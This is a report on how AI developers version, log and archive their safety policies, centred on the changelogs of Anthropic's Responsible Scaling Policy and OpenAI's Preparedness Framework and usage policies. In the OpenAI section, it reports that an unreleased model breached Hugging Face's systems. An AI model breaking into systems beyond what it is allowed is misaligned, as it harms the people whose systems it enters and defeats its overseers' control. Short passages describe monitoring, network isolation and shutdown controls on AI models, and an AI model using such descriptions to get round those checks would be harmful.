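# Versioning, changelogs and archived prior versions of AI developer policies

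## The parts of a public record of policy changes

AI developers publish policies on how they will test their models, what customers may do with them and how the models should behave. A policy is safety-relevant if it sets out what the developer will do, or will require of its models or users, to prevent harm. Many of these policies began as voluntary promises, and developers rewrite them often. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued nine numbered versions of its main safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, all listed in the changelog at the back of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anyone who wants to hold a developer to its word needs the current text and a way to see earlier versions. The public record of changes is the set of dates, notes and old copies that a developer publishes for that purpose, and developers differ a good deal in how much of it they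 keep.

### The documents and the people who rely on them

A safety framework is a developer's policy on testing for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and on the safeguards required at each level of risk. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, traces the practice to September 2023 and counts twelve companies that had published a framework. Regulators and auditors have the most at stake in these texts. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

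A usage policy sets the rules for what customers and users may do with a developer's models. Customers rely on it to know what they may build. OpenAI's terms for teachers, for instance, make access conditional on following its usage policies.

A model specification describes how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI has a Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution. Users and outside researchers need the specification to tell a malfunction from intended behaviour. Developers also use it, as in the RSP, where one of Anthropic's goals is to monitor its development work for training processes or data that are inconsistent with the constitution.

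A developer may also have a general safety or commitments page that summarises its approach or lists promises it has made. Journalists and members of the public are more likely to read such a page than a twenty-page framework.

### What a record can contain

A version label is a number or date that identifies one exact text of a policy, so it works only if the developer never reuses it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text while keeping the same web address or label. Two people who downloaded one of these files at different times could therefore have different texts.

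A policy change has a publication date, when the text appeared, and an effective date, when it starts to apply. The two can be weeks apart, so a log with a single unexplained date leaves readers to guess which one it is. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) printed on 3 October 2025 contains a log entry dated 29 October, so that date cannot be the day of publication. OpenAI's help-centre article *We're updating our Usage Policies* is clearer because it states that the changes take effect on 20 November 2026 and that the previous version applies until then.

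A changelog is a dated list of changes that the developer writes, inside the policy or on its page. An update log is a separate web page on which a developer posts dated notes about a policy and its versions. Either may include a stated reason, the developer's explanation of why it made a change, which readers can then dispute. In its changelog entry for version 2.0 of the RSP, Anthropic reported that it had lengthened the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, and explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to favour frequent testing over thorough testing.

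An archived prior version is the full text of an earlier version that the developer keeps public at a stable address. The November 2023 business terms from OpenAI (2023), for example, remain online at their own address. A copy that somebody else saved is useful, but it is a different kind of record because the developer has not vouched for it. Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores copies of web pages.

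A redline is a copy of the new text that marks every word added or deleted since the previous version. Outsiders can make one if they have both texts. Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* documents free software that fetches companies' terms several times a day and stores a new version whenever the wording changes. Open Terms Archive's comparisons show deleted words in red and added words in green.

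The last part is a notice, such as an e-mail, a banner or a news post, that reaches people who were not already checking the policy. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the RSP in a dated post on the day the version took effect.

With these parts a reader can try to answer five questions about any revision:

- What changed?
- When?
- Why?
- What did the text say before?
- How would a reader have learned of it?

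The fifth question is easy to overlook. A reader who suspects a change and has time to compare both versions can often work out what changed, but someone who read the policy once, built a product or a legal argument on it, and has no reason to open it again is much less likely to find out.

### One added word

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains the sentence "We test every model before release." On 10 June the developer publishes a revision that changes it to "We test every major model before release." The changelog entry is "clarified wording". The developer does not define "major" anywhere.

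Zhu counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters at least one of six things: scope, threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. The new word makes a material change because it alters scope. A reader who only watches for "will" turning into "may" would miss it, since "we test" is as firm as before. Zhu considered scoring only the strength of obligations but rejected the idea because most of the material changes in the frameworks were of other types.

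An older test leads to the same conclusion. W3C (2003), the web standards consortium, called a change substantive if someone could reasonably expect it to invalidate a person's review of the document or experience of implementing it. An auditor who had read the old sentence and concluded that the developer tested its small models would have to redo that part of the review.

The new promise covers fewer models than the old one, even if the developer never tested small variants of existing models and the new sentence describes its practice more accurately. In that case the old sentence was false, and readers who relied on it would want to know. "Clarified" is a common word in real notices (two of the four items in OpenAI's help-centre article begin with it), and it may be accurate there, but nobody can check without the earlier text.

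The information a reader can recover depends on what the developer published. Each row of the table assumes the reader has the current policy and one other item.

| The reader also has | What changed | When | Why | Earlier wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "last updated" date | Unknown | Date of the latest revision only | Unknown | Lost |
| The changelog entry | Some wording, somewhere | Yes | "Clarity", on the developer's word | Lost |
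| The archived prior version | "Major" added, once the reader compares the texts | Only if the files carry dates | Unknown | Complete |
| A redline | "Major" added, already marked | Only if the file carries a date | Unknown | Recoverable from the marks |

A date alone is the least informative of these, and it becomes less informative over time because each new date overwrites the last, so readers can't count the revisions. Some pages give only a relative date. OpenAI's help-centre article is stamped "Updated: 9 days ago", which means nothing in a saved copy. Open Terms Archive filters out such dates as noise because they change daily while the terms stay the same.

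The changelog entry can do more harm than the date because it appears to explain what changed, and a reader who trusts it will stop looking.

An archived version lets readers check the developer's other statements, including a claim that an edit only "clarified wording". Readers have to compare the versions themselves, but software does this in seconds. A redline saves them this work, but it gives every edit the same prominence, so a change to the word "major" might appear among forty corrected commas. Zhu examined the redline that Anthropic published for version 3.1 of the RSP and found fifteen marked passages. Six were editorial, and the other nine made up five material changes. For two of those five, Anthropic had not stated anywhere whether the change strengthened or weakened the commitment. A redline also shows only the changes from one version to the next. If a developer narrows a promise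 slightly in each of three revisions, someone who last read the policy three versions ago needs the old text to see the full change.

As for the fifth question, none of the four helps the person who read the policy in March. Only notice does that.

### Silent edits, incompletely logged changes and open weakenings

The developer could have made the same one-word change in three ways, and they deserve different names.

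It could have inserted "major" without changing the date, the version label or the changelog. That would have been a silent edit, meaning a substantive change to a public policy with no notice, new date or log entry.

In the example, the developer announced a revision and described it as "clarified wording". That is an incompletely logged change, one made in an announced revision but left out of the developer's description or misdescribed there. A new "last updated" date with no description also counts, because readers know that the developer revised something but not what.

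The developer could also have written, "We have narrowed pre-release testing to major models, meaning those trained from scratch, because testing every variant delayed fixes." This statement openly announces the weakening. The same models go untested as in the other two cases, but customers, regulators and the developer's own staff can object on the day the policy changes.

These names apply to individual changes, and a single revision may contain more than one kind. In February 2026, Anthropic explained at length why version 3.0 of the RSP dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. According to Zhu, this explanation did not identify the removal of another commitment, which was to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

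Zhu uses slightly different terms, classifying a change by whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that a given commitment had changed and in which direction. "Narrowed testing to major models" is announced. "Revised the section on pre-release testing" is partly announced, because it identifies the section but not the direction of the change. "Clarified wording" is silent, because generic lines do not count. Zhu's silent changes are therefore incompletely logged changes in the sense above, because the developer did publish an account but omitted the change from it. The nine files that developers replaced under an unchanged label come closest to silent edits in the strict sense, and two of those replacements were material. None of these categories implies a motive, since the log entry can be the same whether the employee who wrote it was hurried or calculating.

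### Hard cases

Zhu does not count typing corrections as material changes, nor rewording that keeps the same force, nor updated cross-references. The rules in W3C (2023), which W3C (2025) replaced in August 2025, make similar distinctions. A working group must disclose that it has made substantive changes and should disclose that it has made editorial ones, while corrections that leave the text untouched form a separate class. But somebody has to decide what is merely a correction. A participant in W3C's Revising W3C Process Community Group disliked any exemption for grammatical fixes because they can seem trivial and still change what counts as conforming to a standard. In a policy, for instance, "We test our models, which can write code, before release" covers every model, but without the commas it covers only the models that can write code. A reasonable rule is that true typing corrections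 can share one line instead of having their own entries, as with "minor typo and formatting corrections" in Anthropic's July 2026 changelog entry. The corrected version still needs a new label or date, and the old text has to stay available so that others can check the developer's judgement.

A change to a footnote counts like any other change to the text. Version 2.2 of the RSP only amended a footnote. The amendment excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic's set of protections against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic (2026) described the revision as minor but gave it a version number, a changelog entry and a redline, so readers can judge for themselves how minor it was. By contrast, Zhu points to a footnote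 in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework under which models derived from one below the "High" risk threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This change was incompletely logged, because none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog for that version covers the footnote.

Changes to linked documents are harder to record, because they can change what a policy promises without changing its text. Suppose the invented policy had read "We test every model before release, as set out in our testing guide," and the developer then cut the guide from five tests to two. The policy's wording would be identical and a redline of it would be blank. Similarly, OpenAI's terms for teachers incorporate the usage policies by reference, so they change whenever those policies do. The sensible reading is that a change to a linked document counts as a change to the policy whenever a promise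 in the policy depends on it, and that the linked document needs its own record. For example, Anthropic revises its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that the RSP requires, separately from the RSP and has undertaken to keep past versions at the same link. The same reasoning applies when a promise moves from one document to another. Zhu found that version 3.0 of the RSP dropped Anthropic's security-audit commitments, which reappeared in altered form in a separate compliance document. Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention the move, so someone who read only the RSP would conclude that the commitments were gone.

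Moving a page to a new address without changing its wording is not a substantive change, so the developer owes readers only a redirect and a log entry. Without them, much of the record can be lost, because outsiders file their copies by address. Open Terms Archive's software, for example, fetches each document from an address that someone has entered in a settings file. If that address stops working, the history stops until someone corrects it. If the developer also rewrites a sentence during the move, that is an edit like any other, but readers are unusually likely to miss it because the new page may have no earlier version to compare it with.

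## How developers log changes to their safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish revisions to their safety frameworks, but they document the changes differently. Anthropic keeps a running log of notes, a changelog inside the policy and a list of old versions. OpenAI has published two dated texts, and released the April 2025 one with an announcement and an appendix of changes. In 2026 each company decided it had reached a threshold defined in its own framework, which made it important to know exactly which wording was in force on a given day.

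### Anthropic's update page

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its framework in October 2024, it committed to maintaining a public page about the framework. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reproduces the version 2.0 entry, which lists the page among the company's new accountability measures. The page was to hold overviews of past test reports, news about the policy and future plans, so Anthropic intended it to be more than a list of edits.

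A copy of Anthropic's page from 1 July 2026 opens with a "last updated" date of 26 May 2026. It then lists the current and prior versions with their effective dates, followed by dated notes going back to October 2024. The list ends at version 3.3 because version 3.4 took effect a week after the copy was made. The table below combines this list with the changelog in version 3.4.

| Version | Effective date | Redline on the page | Entry in the policy's own changelog |
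|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | None (first version) | "Initial version" |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | No | Eleven changes under separate headings, most with reasons |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No | Two groups of changes, one with a reason |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Yes | One change, with a reason |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No | One line and a link to a news post |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Yes | Three changes, which Anthropic called mostly clarifying |
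| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Yes | Three changes, no reasons |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Yes | Three changes, one with a brief reason |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Unconfirmed | Five changes, three with reasons |

Anthropic issued four versions of its safety framework in the first 29 months and then five between late February and early July 2026. Checking it once a year would have been enough to keep up with the changes until 2025, but not after that.

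The redlines start with version 2.2, and every later revision on the July list has one except 3.0. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy for 3.0, so a redline would have marked nearly every line and been close to useless. The changelog entry doesn't help much either, with only a sentence calling the update a comprehensive rewrite and a link to Anthropic's explanation elsewhere. If that link breaks, the changelog will contain no details of the policy's largest revision. Readers can turn to outside accounts such as GovAI's commentary, which traces the original promise to pause development and the procedural commitments through versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 before covering 3.0. The missing redline for 2.1 is harder to excuse, because Anthropic called those updates minor and a redline would have taken little effort and spared readers a comparison by hand.

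Most versions are easy to tell apart. Anthropic issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) as separate files, each with its version number and effective date on the cover. Its announcement of version 3.0 links to an address that contains the version number, so the link should still lead to the right text after the next revision. The file for version 2.0 was still online on 30 April 2025, a month after version 2.1 replaced it.

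The early labels are less consistent. The cover of version 2.0 has an effective date but no version number, and Anthropic's changelog also calls that version "RSP-2024". The next version is called both "RSP-2025" and version 2.1, but the first name is ambiguous because Anthropic also issued version 2.2 in 2025. There are also two files of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). One dates from 2 April 2025 and the other from 13 April, but their covers have the same label and effective date. It is unconfirmed whether the two texts are identical. If they differ, "version 2.1" does not identify one exact text.

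In section 4 of version 3.4, Anthropic also sets rules for changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body that selects some of the board's members. Anthropic must then publish the new version on or before its effective date and record the differences in the changelog. Because it can publish on the effective date itself, outsiders may get no advance notice.

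The same section of Anthropic's policy commits the company to keeping the current version on its website but makes no such commitment for earlier versions. This is odd, because Anthropic does promise to keep past versions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In practice, the company has kept old versions of the policy on its list, going back to version 1.0, but it could remove them and the redlines without breaching the policy.

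### Two logs with different contents

In the note for version 3.1, Anthropic wrote that future changes would be "logged both on this page and in a changelog in the policy document itself". The two logs are nearly identical for versions 3.2 and 3.3, but for several other versions they differ enough that someone who reads only one will miss something.

The October 2024 note is the longest on the page and contains very little about what changed in version 2.0. Most of it is a set of non-binding plans for ASL-3 safeguards, the tier of protections that Anthropic was then preparing for more dangerous models. The plans include filters on what users ask and what models answer, and controls on staff access to model weights. The rest is an account of four occasions on which Anthropic had not met the full letter of the first policy:

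- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the old text required an update.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.
- In one domain, the evaluations were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned between current models and a danger threshold.

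Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. Two of them are useful to read beside the policy's changelog, where Anthropic explains that it lengthened the interval between assessments for the sake of thoroughness and dropped the sixfold margin because the science of evaluation could not yet support such a precise figure. Both reasons may be sound, but Anthropic had also just missed the old interval and had not designed all its tests to establish the margin. Neither log alone makes it plain that the company relaxed two rules after falling short of them.

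The changelog's headings also need careful reading. Under "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models", Anthropic discloses that it removed a commitment to protect models at ASL-2, the tier below ASL-3, against scaled attacks and distillation attacks, in which somebody trains a copy of a model on its outputs. Anthropic explains that models at that tier had not reached potentially harmful levels of capability. It is open about the weakening, but a reader skimming the headings would take the change for a clarification. Anthropic also says the 2.0 entry describes the "most notable" changes, so the entry may omit others.

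Version 2.1 has a similar problem, and here the page is less complete than the changelog. Anthropic reported in both that it had adopted a general commitment to re-examine its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards, which the changelog lists under the heading "Iterative Commitment". It reported only in the changelog that it had decided not to keep a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level before developing models at the level below.

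For version 2.2, the page describes the change and refers readers to the changelog in the PDF for the reasoning. There, Anthropic argues that its chemical and biological threat models involve large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, and that this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through an employee stealing the weights.

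Anthropic's two accounts of version 3.1 don't agree about how much changed. On the page, Anthropic described two updates, neither of which significantly altered the substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. In the changelog, it listed a third update, about how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, the periodic assessments introduced in version 3.0. It also wrote there that the new definition of its AI research threshold "involves some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent". The two statements are compatible if a change can be substantive without being significant, but that is a fine distinction between two records of the same revision, and readers can settle the question only by checking the redline.

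### A short entry and a detailed one

The entry for version 3.3 lists three changes in a single sentence. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", refined its approach to "off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models", and made minor changes to terminology.

The entry identifies two places where the policy changed but not the direction of either change. A reader can't tell whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach, or whether Anthropic will now publish more or fewer analyses of individual models. In Zhu's terms, the changes are partly announced. The effective date is clear, but the reason for the first change is so general that it would fit almost any edit to a threshold, and the entry gives no reason for the second. The entry also omits the earlier wording, but Anthropic published a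 redline and kept version 3.2 on the list, so a reader who checks them can recover everything except the reasons.

The entry for version 3.4 is much better. In its second item, Anthropic promises to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, "rather than with all regular-clearance Anthropic staff". This wording gives both the old rule and the new one, and shows that access is narrowing. Anthropic's reason is that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows. Employees who lose access, and outsiders who think wide internal readership is a useful check, can see exactly which change to object to.

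The first item is longer and covers a harder subject, the threshold for automated AI research. Part of this threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automation of the research. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic explains in the changelog that people had raised a difficult case in which progress is steady or even slowing, yet dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company decided that this case does not count, because the threshold is meant to capture the beginning of a self-reinforcing process. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

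That item fully explains why the threshold changed and which cases now fall outside it, but readers still need the text of 3.3 to see the previous wording. The remaining items are shorter. Risk Reports now cover the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, which Anthropic says avoids rushing in late developments. Anthropic must disclose its redactions at a high level, which it says it already did. It also "clarifies" that different outside reviewers may each review a different part of a report. This change is partly substantive, since it means that no single reviewer has to see the whole report.

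The dated entries also let readers trace one promise through several revisions. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in version 2.0 and split it into two levels in 2.1. In 3.0 it referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In 3.1 it specified that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and in 3.4 it excluded the steady-progress case. The last two edits came within about three months of each other, when the company may have been near the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, reports that Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its August Risk Report. METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July,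 though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

None of this shows that Anthropic changed the threshold's definition to avoid crossing it, and its explanation for the July edit is reasonable. But because the company kept its earlier definitions, outsiders can put the edits and the measurements in order, which they couldn't do with only the latest one.

The weakest part of both entries is how readers were notified of the changes. Version 3.0 had a news post, but readers would have found the later revisions mainly by returning to the page. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August does repeat the changes, in a section on revisions to the RSP since the previous report. The section is grouped by subject, with headings for the two revised thresholds, coverage dates, redactions and governance. This helps readers who missed several versions, since they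 don't have to piece together what happened to one threshold from four separate entries. But the report came up to four months after the changes.

### Entries that leave the policy unchanged

Several notes on Anthropic's page record no edit to the policy, and some of these describe how the company applied it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might engage in sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Anthropic made that promise at the launch and not in the policy, so a reader of the policy would probably learn of it from this note.

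Anthropic's notes on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) also cover related documents. On 24 March 2026, the company posted an updated policy on reporting RSP breaches and protecting staff who report them. It disclosed that it had released the policy internally in February, about a month earlier. The update gave staff more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The 2 April note covers both version 3.1 of the RSP and the Roadmap. In it, Anthropic reported meeting two of its safety goals, including launching its planned "moonshot" research projects.

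Anthropic now keeps a separate record for its Roadmap, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026; copy from 20 October 2026), where it archives each goal once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" it. The first archived goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. The page contains the goal as Anthropic set it on 19 February 2026, with its target date of 1 January 2027, and a note that the company completed it on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October.

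Keeping the old wording next to the claim of success is a good idea, and it would work for safety frameworks too. For example, the goal covered safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons, and the completion note starts with a comparison on the biological weapons classifiers. A reader who can see the goal knows to check that the evidence covers both. The word "meaningfully" lets Anthropic choose what to archive, although Anthropic says that a separate list on the Roadmap records every change. The archive is organised by goal. The RSP requires Anthropic to keep complete past Roadmaps too, but it is unconfirmed whether it does.

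The page had a gap in November 2026. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. This decision was far more consequential than the one it had logged in February. Anthropic disclosed it in an amended prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August Risk Report. Two days is not long, and Anthropic had said that more reports would follow, but anyone relying on the update page to follow the policy would have missed the news, at least at first.

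The prospectus has a better revision history on this point than the page does, because each amendment is a separate public document. Zinner could therefore find the edits by comparing the versions of 26 October, 2 November and 10 November, without needing Anthropic to describe them. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In the second, it added that this had already happened. In the third, it dropped a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

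Zinner still linked to version 3.4 of the policy on 12 November. That version may soon be replaced, since UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic was considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. It is unconfirmed whether a later version has since appeared.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

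OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. The company called the text a living document and referred to "each version" of it, so it expected revisions from the start. "Beta" is a weak version label, though, because it names a stage of development and would still apply to a corrected version of the beta.

The next version came sixteen months later. The first page of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reads "Version 2. Last updated: 15th April, 2025". This is clearer than "Beta", but "last updated" is not the same as an effective date, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would label a small correction version 2.1 or change the date and keep the number 2. Anthropic's practice is clear, since it gave a new number even to a revision of a single footnote.

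OpenAI's dated announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), opens by promising only improvements: "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", stronger requirements for reducing those risks, and clearer guidance on how the company evaluates and discloses them. The next day, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can sharpen its focus by removing a risk from its list, but the news report was more useful to readers concerned about disinformation.

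The other description is the changelog in Appendix A of the framework. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on it because it was incomplete. Zhu found that it left out the footnote on derived models, which supports the warning. The changelog was useful, but it was no substitute for comparing the two versions of the framework.

That comparison requires the beta (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI's file was online on 24 November 2024, before version 2 replaced it, but it is unconfirmed whether it is still at that address. On 13 June 2026 the text was in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies that researchers at Georgetown University maintain. AGORA's copy is a transcription with at least one error, a lower-case L for the last letter of "OpenAI". This one is harmless, but such errors are why a lawyer or auditor would prefer the developer's own file.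 It is also unconfirmed whether a redline between the beta and version 2 exists.

The framework became harder to follow in the summer of 2026. In July an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI published an update on its safety practices and, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, said that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated back to 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also described a rewrite and linked it to evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, was near the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* said more mildly that OpenAI was looking to "evolve" the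 document.

By then, OpenAI had already begun monitoring models more closely throughout development, building in safeguards earlier and isolating risky work from the network. Infosecurity Magazine describes a new monitoring system that is meant to issue an alert within half an hour of detecting worrying behaviour, and a rule that OpenAI must watch advanced models more closely if they have access to outside tools. One would expect to find such rules in a safety framework, but OpenAI announced them in a separate post, so a reader who had only version 2 would have had an outdated picture that understated its safeguards.

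Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. The post linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to the April 2025 announcement, so readers could work out that OpenAI was applying the text it had just said it was rewriting. Unlike the address for Anthropic's version 3.0, the link contains no version number. If OpenAI ever reuses the page to announce a new framework, the September post will appear to refer to rules that did not exist when it was written.

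The current state of the rewrite is unclear. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI published safeguards on 18 November for the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

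It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has published a "version 3" of its Preparedness Framework, or whether these rules replace the framework, supplement it or stand alone. If OpenAI put the rules in a new version, a changelog could compare them with the old ones, but if they stand alone, OpenAI could revise either document without changing the other, and readers would need to follow both. OpenAI could have cleared this up in August by posting a dated note, as Anthropic does between versions, to tell readers that a rewrite was under way, that version 2 still applied and that certain practices had already gone beyond it.

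### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

METR's survey of safety frameworks covers twelve companies, including Google DeepMind (with its Frontier Safety Framework), Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. For these five, it has not been confirmed on the developers' own sites what the current version is labelled, whether there is a list of changes with reasons, or whether each superseded text is still at its old address.

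Zhu's count of files replaced under an unchanged address or label is a total for all twelve developers, so it doesn't count against any one of these five. It is still some reason not to assume that they preserve their old texts, and it means that a version number on the current file would settle very little. To check, a reader has to open a link saved before the latest revision and see which document it leads to now.

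The table sets out the confirmed record for each framework. "Unconfirmed" means that the item may well exist.

| Developer | Version label | List of changes | Stated reasons | Earlier texts on its own site | Redline | Date of copy checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Number and effective date; 2.0 had only a date on its cover | Yes, in the policy and on the update page | Yes for many changes, though 3.2 has none and 3.0 relies on a link | Listed from 1.0 onwards | For 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3; unconfirmed for 3.4 | Page: 1 July 2026. Version 3.4: 17 August 2026 |
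| OpenAI | "Beta", then "Version 2" with a "last updated" date | Yes for version 2, but incomplete | General aims in the announcement; reasons for each change unconfirmed | Beta online in November 2024; unconfirmed since | Unconfirmed | Announcement: 19 June 2026. Version 2: 16 April 2025. Beta: 24 November 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |
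| Meta | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |
| xAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |
| Microsoft | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |
| Amazon | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |

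## OpenAI's usage-policy changelog and how other usage policies record changes

OpenAI began its usage-policy changelog in February 2021, more than two years before Anthropic issued the first RSP, and still publishes it at the end of the policies. The version effective 20 November 2026 lists 14 changes. Nine date from the first 21 months, when the policies were guidelines for outside developers, whose applications OpenAI reviewed. The other five cover the four years since, during which the policies came to apply to everyone who uses ChatGPT.

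### Fourteen entries

The last column of the table shows whether somebody who read only the entry could tell which rule changed, and whether it became stricter or looser.

| Entry date | OpenAI's description, shortened | Rule and direction clear? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Feb 2021 | Clarified that Tweet and Instagram generators are impermissible | Yes |
| 12 Mar 2021 | Added case-by-case requirements; small edits | Stricter, but for unknown uses |
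| 4 Aug 2021 | Added information on code generation | Subject only |
| 15 Nov 2021 | Added "Content guidelines"; changed bullets on approved and disallowed uses; renamed the document | Location only |
| 19 Jan 2022 | Simplified guidelines on copywriting and articles | Subject only |
| 9 Mar 2022 | "Refactored into 'App Review'" | No |
| 7 Jun 2022 | Refactored into categories of applications | No |
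| 25 Oct 2022 | Compliant developers no longer wait for approval; "outcomes-based approach" | Yes, for the approval rule |
| 9 Nov 2022 | Developers no longer register applications; OpenAI monitors for violations | Yes |
| 15 Feb 2023 | Combined two policies; more specific guidance on high-risk industries | Subject only |
| 10 Jan 2024 | "Clearer", with more service-specific guidance | No |
| 29 Jan 2025 | Clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws" | No |
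| 29 Oct 2025 | One set of policies across all products | No |
| 21 Oct 2026 | Five subjects, from model training to national security | For some subjects |

Two of the clearest entries, from autumn 2022, record OpenAI loosening its controls. It stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register. Both changes immediately affected what developers had to do, which is probably why the entries are written so plainly.

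Programmers use "refactored" to mean reorganising code without changing what it does. Taken literally, the word implies that no rule changed in March or June 2022, but nobody can check this without the old texts.

The entries became more general as the policies came to cover more people. The January 2025 entry doesn't name the prohibitions OpenAI was clarifying or the relevant laws. The October 2025 text includes bans on social scoring, on inferring emotions at work and on some biometric identification. These closely match practices that the EU AI Act forbids, and the Act's prohibitions began to apply four days after the January entry. The entry may therefore refer to them, but customers shouldn't have to guess.

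The October 2025 entry has a different weakness. It refers to "a universal set of policies" but doesn't say what changed. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note on the revision, concentrates on professional advice and says OpenAI made explicit that its tools do not replace professional medical or legal advice. Readers could not learn this from the changelog entry.

### The ban on military and warfare uses

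Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with examples including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare". The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* (2024) printed screenshots of both versions.

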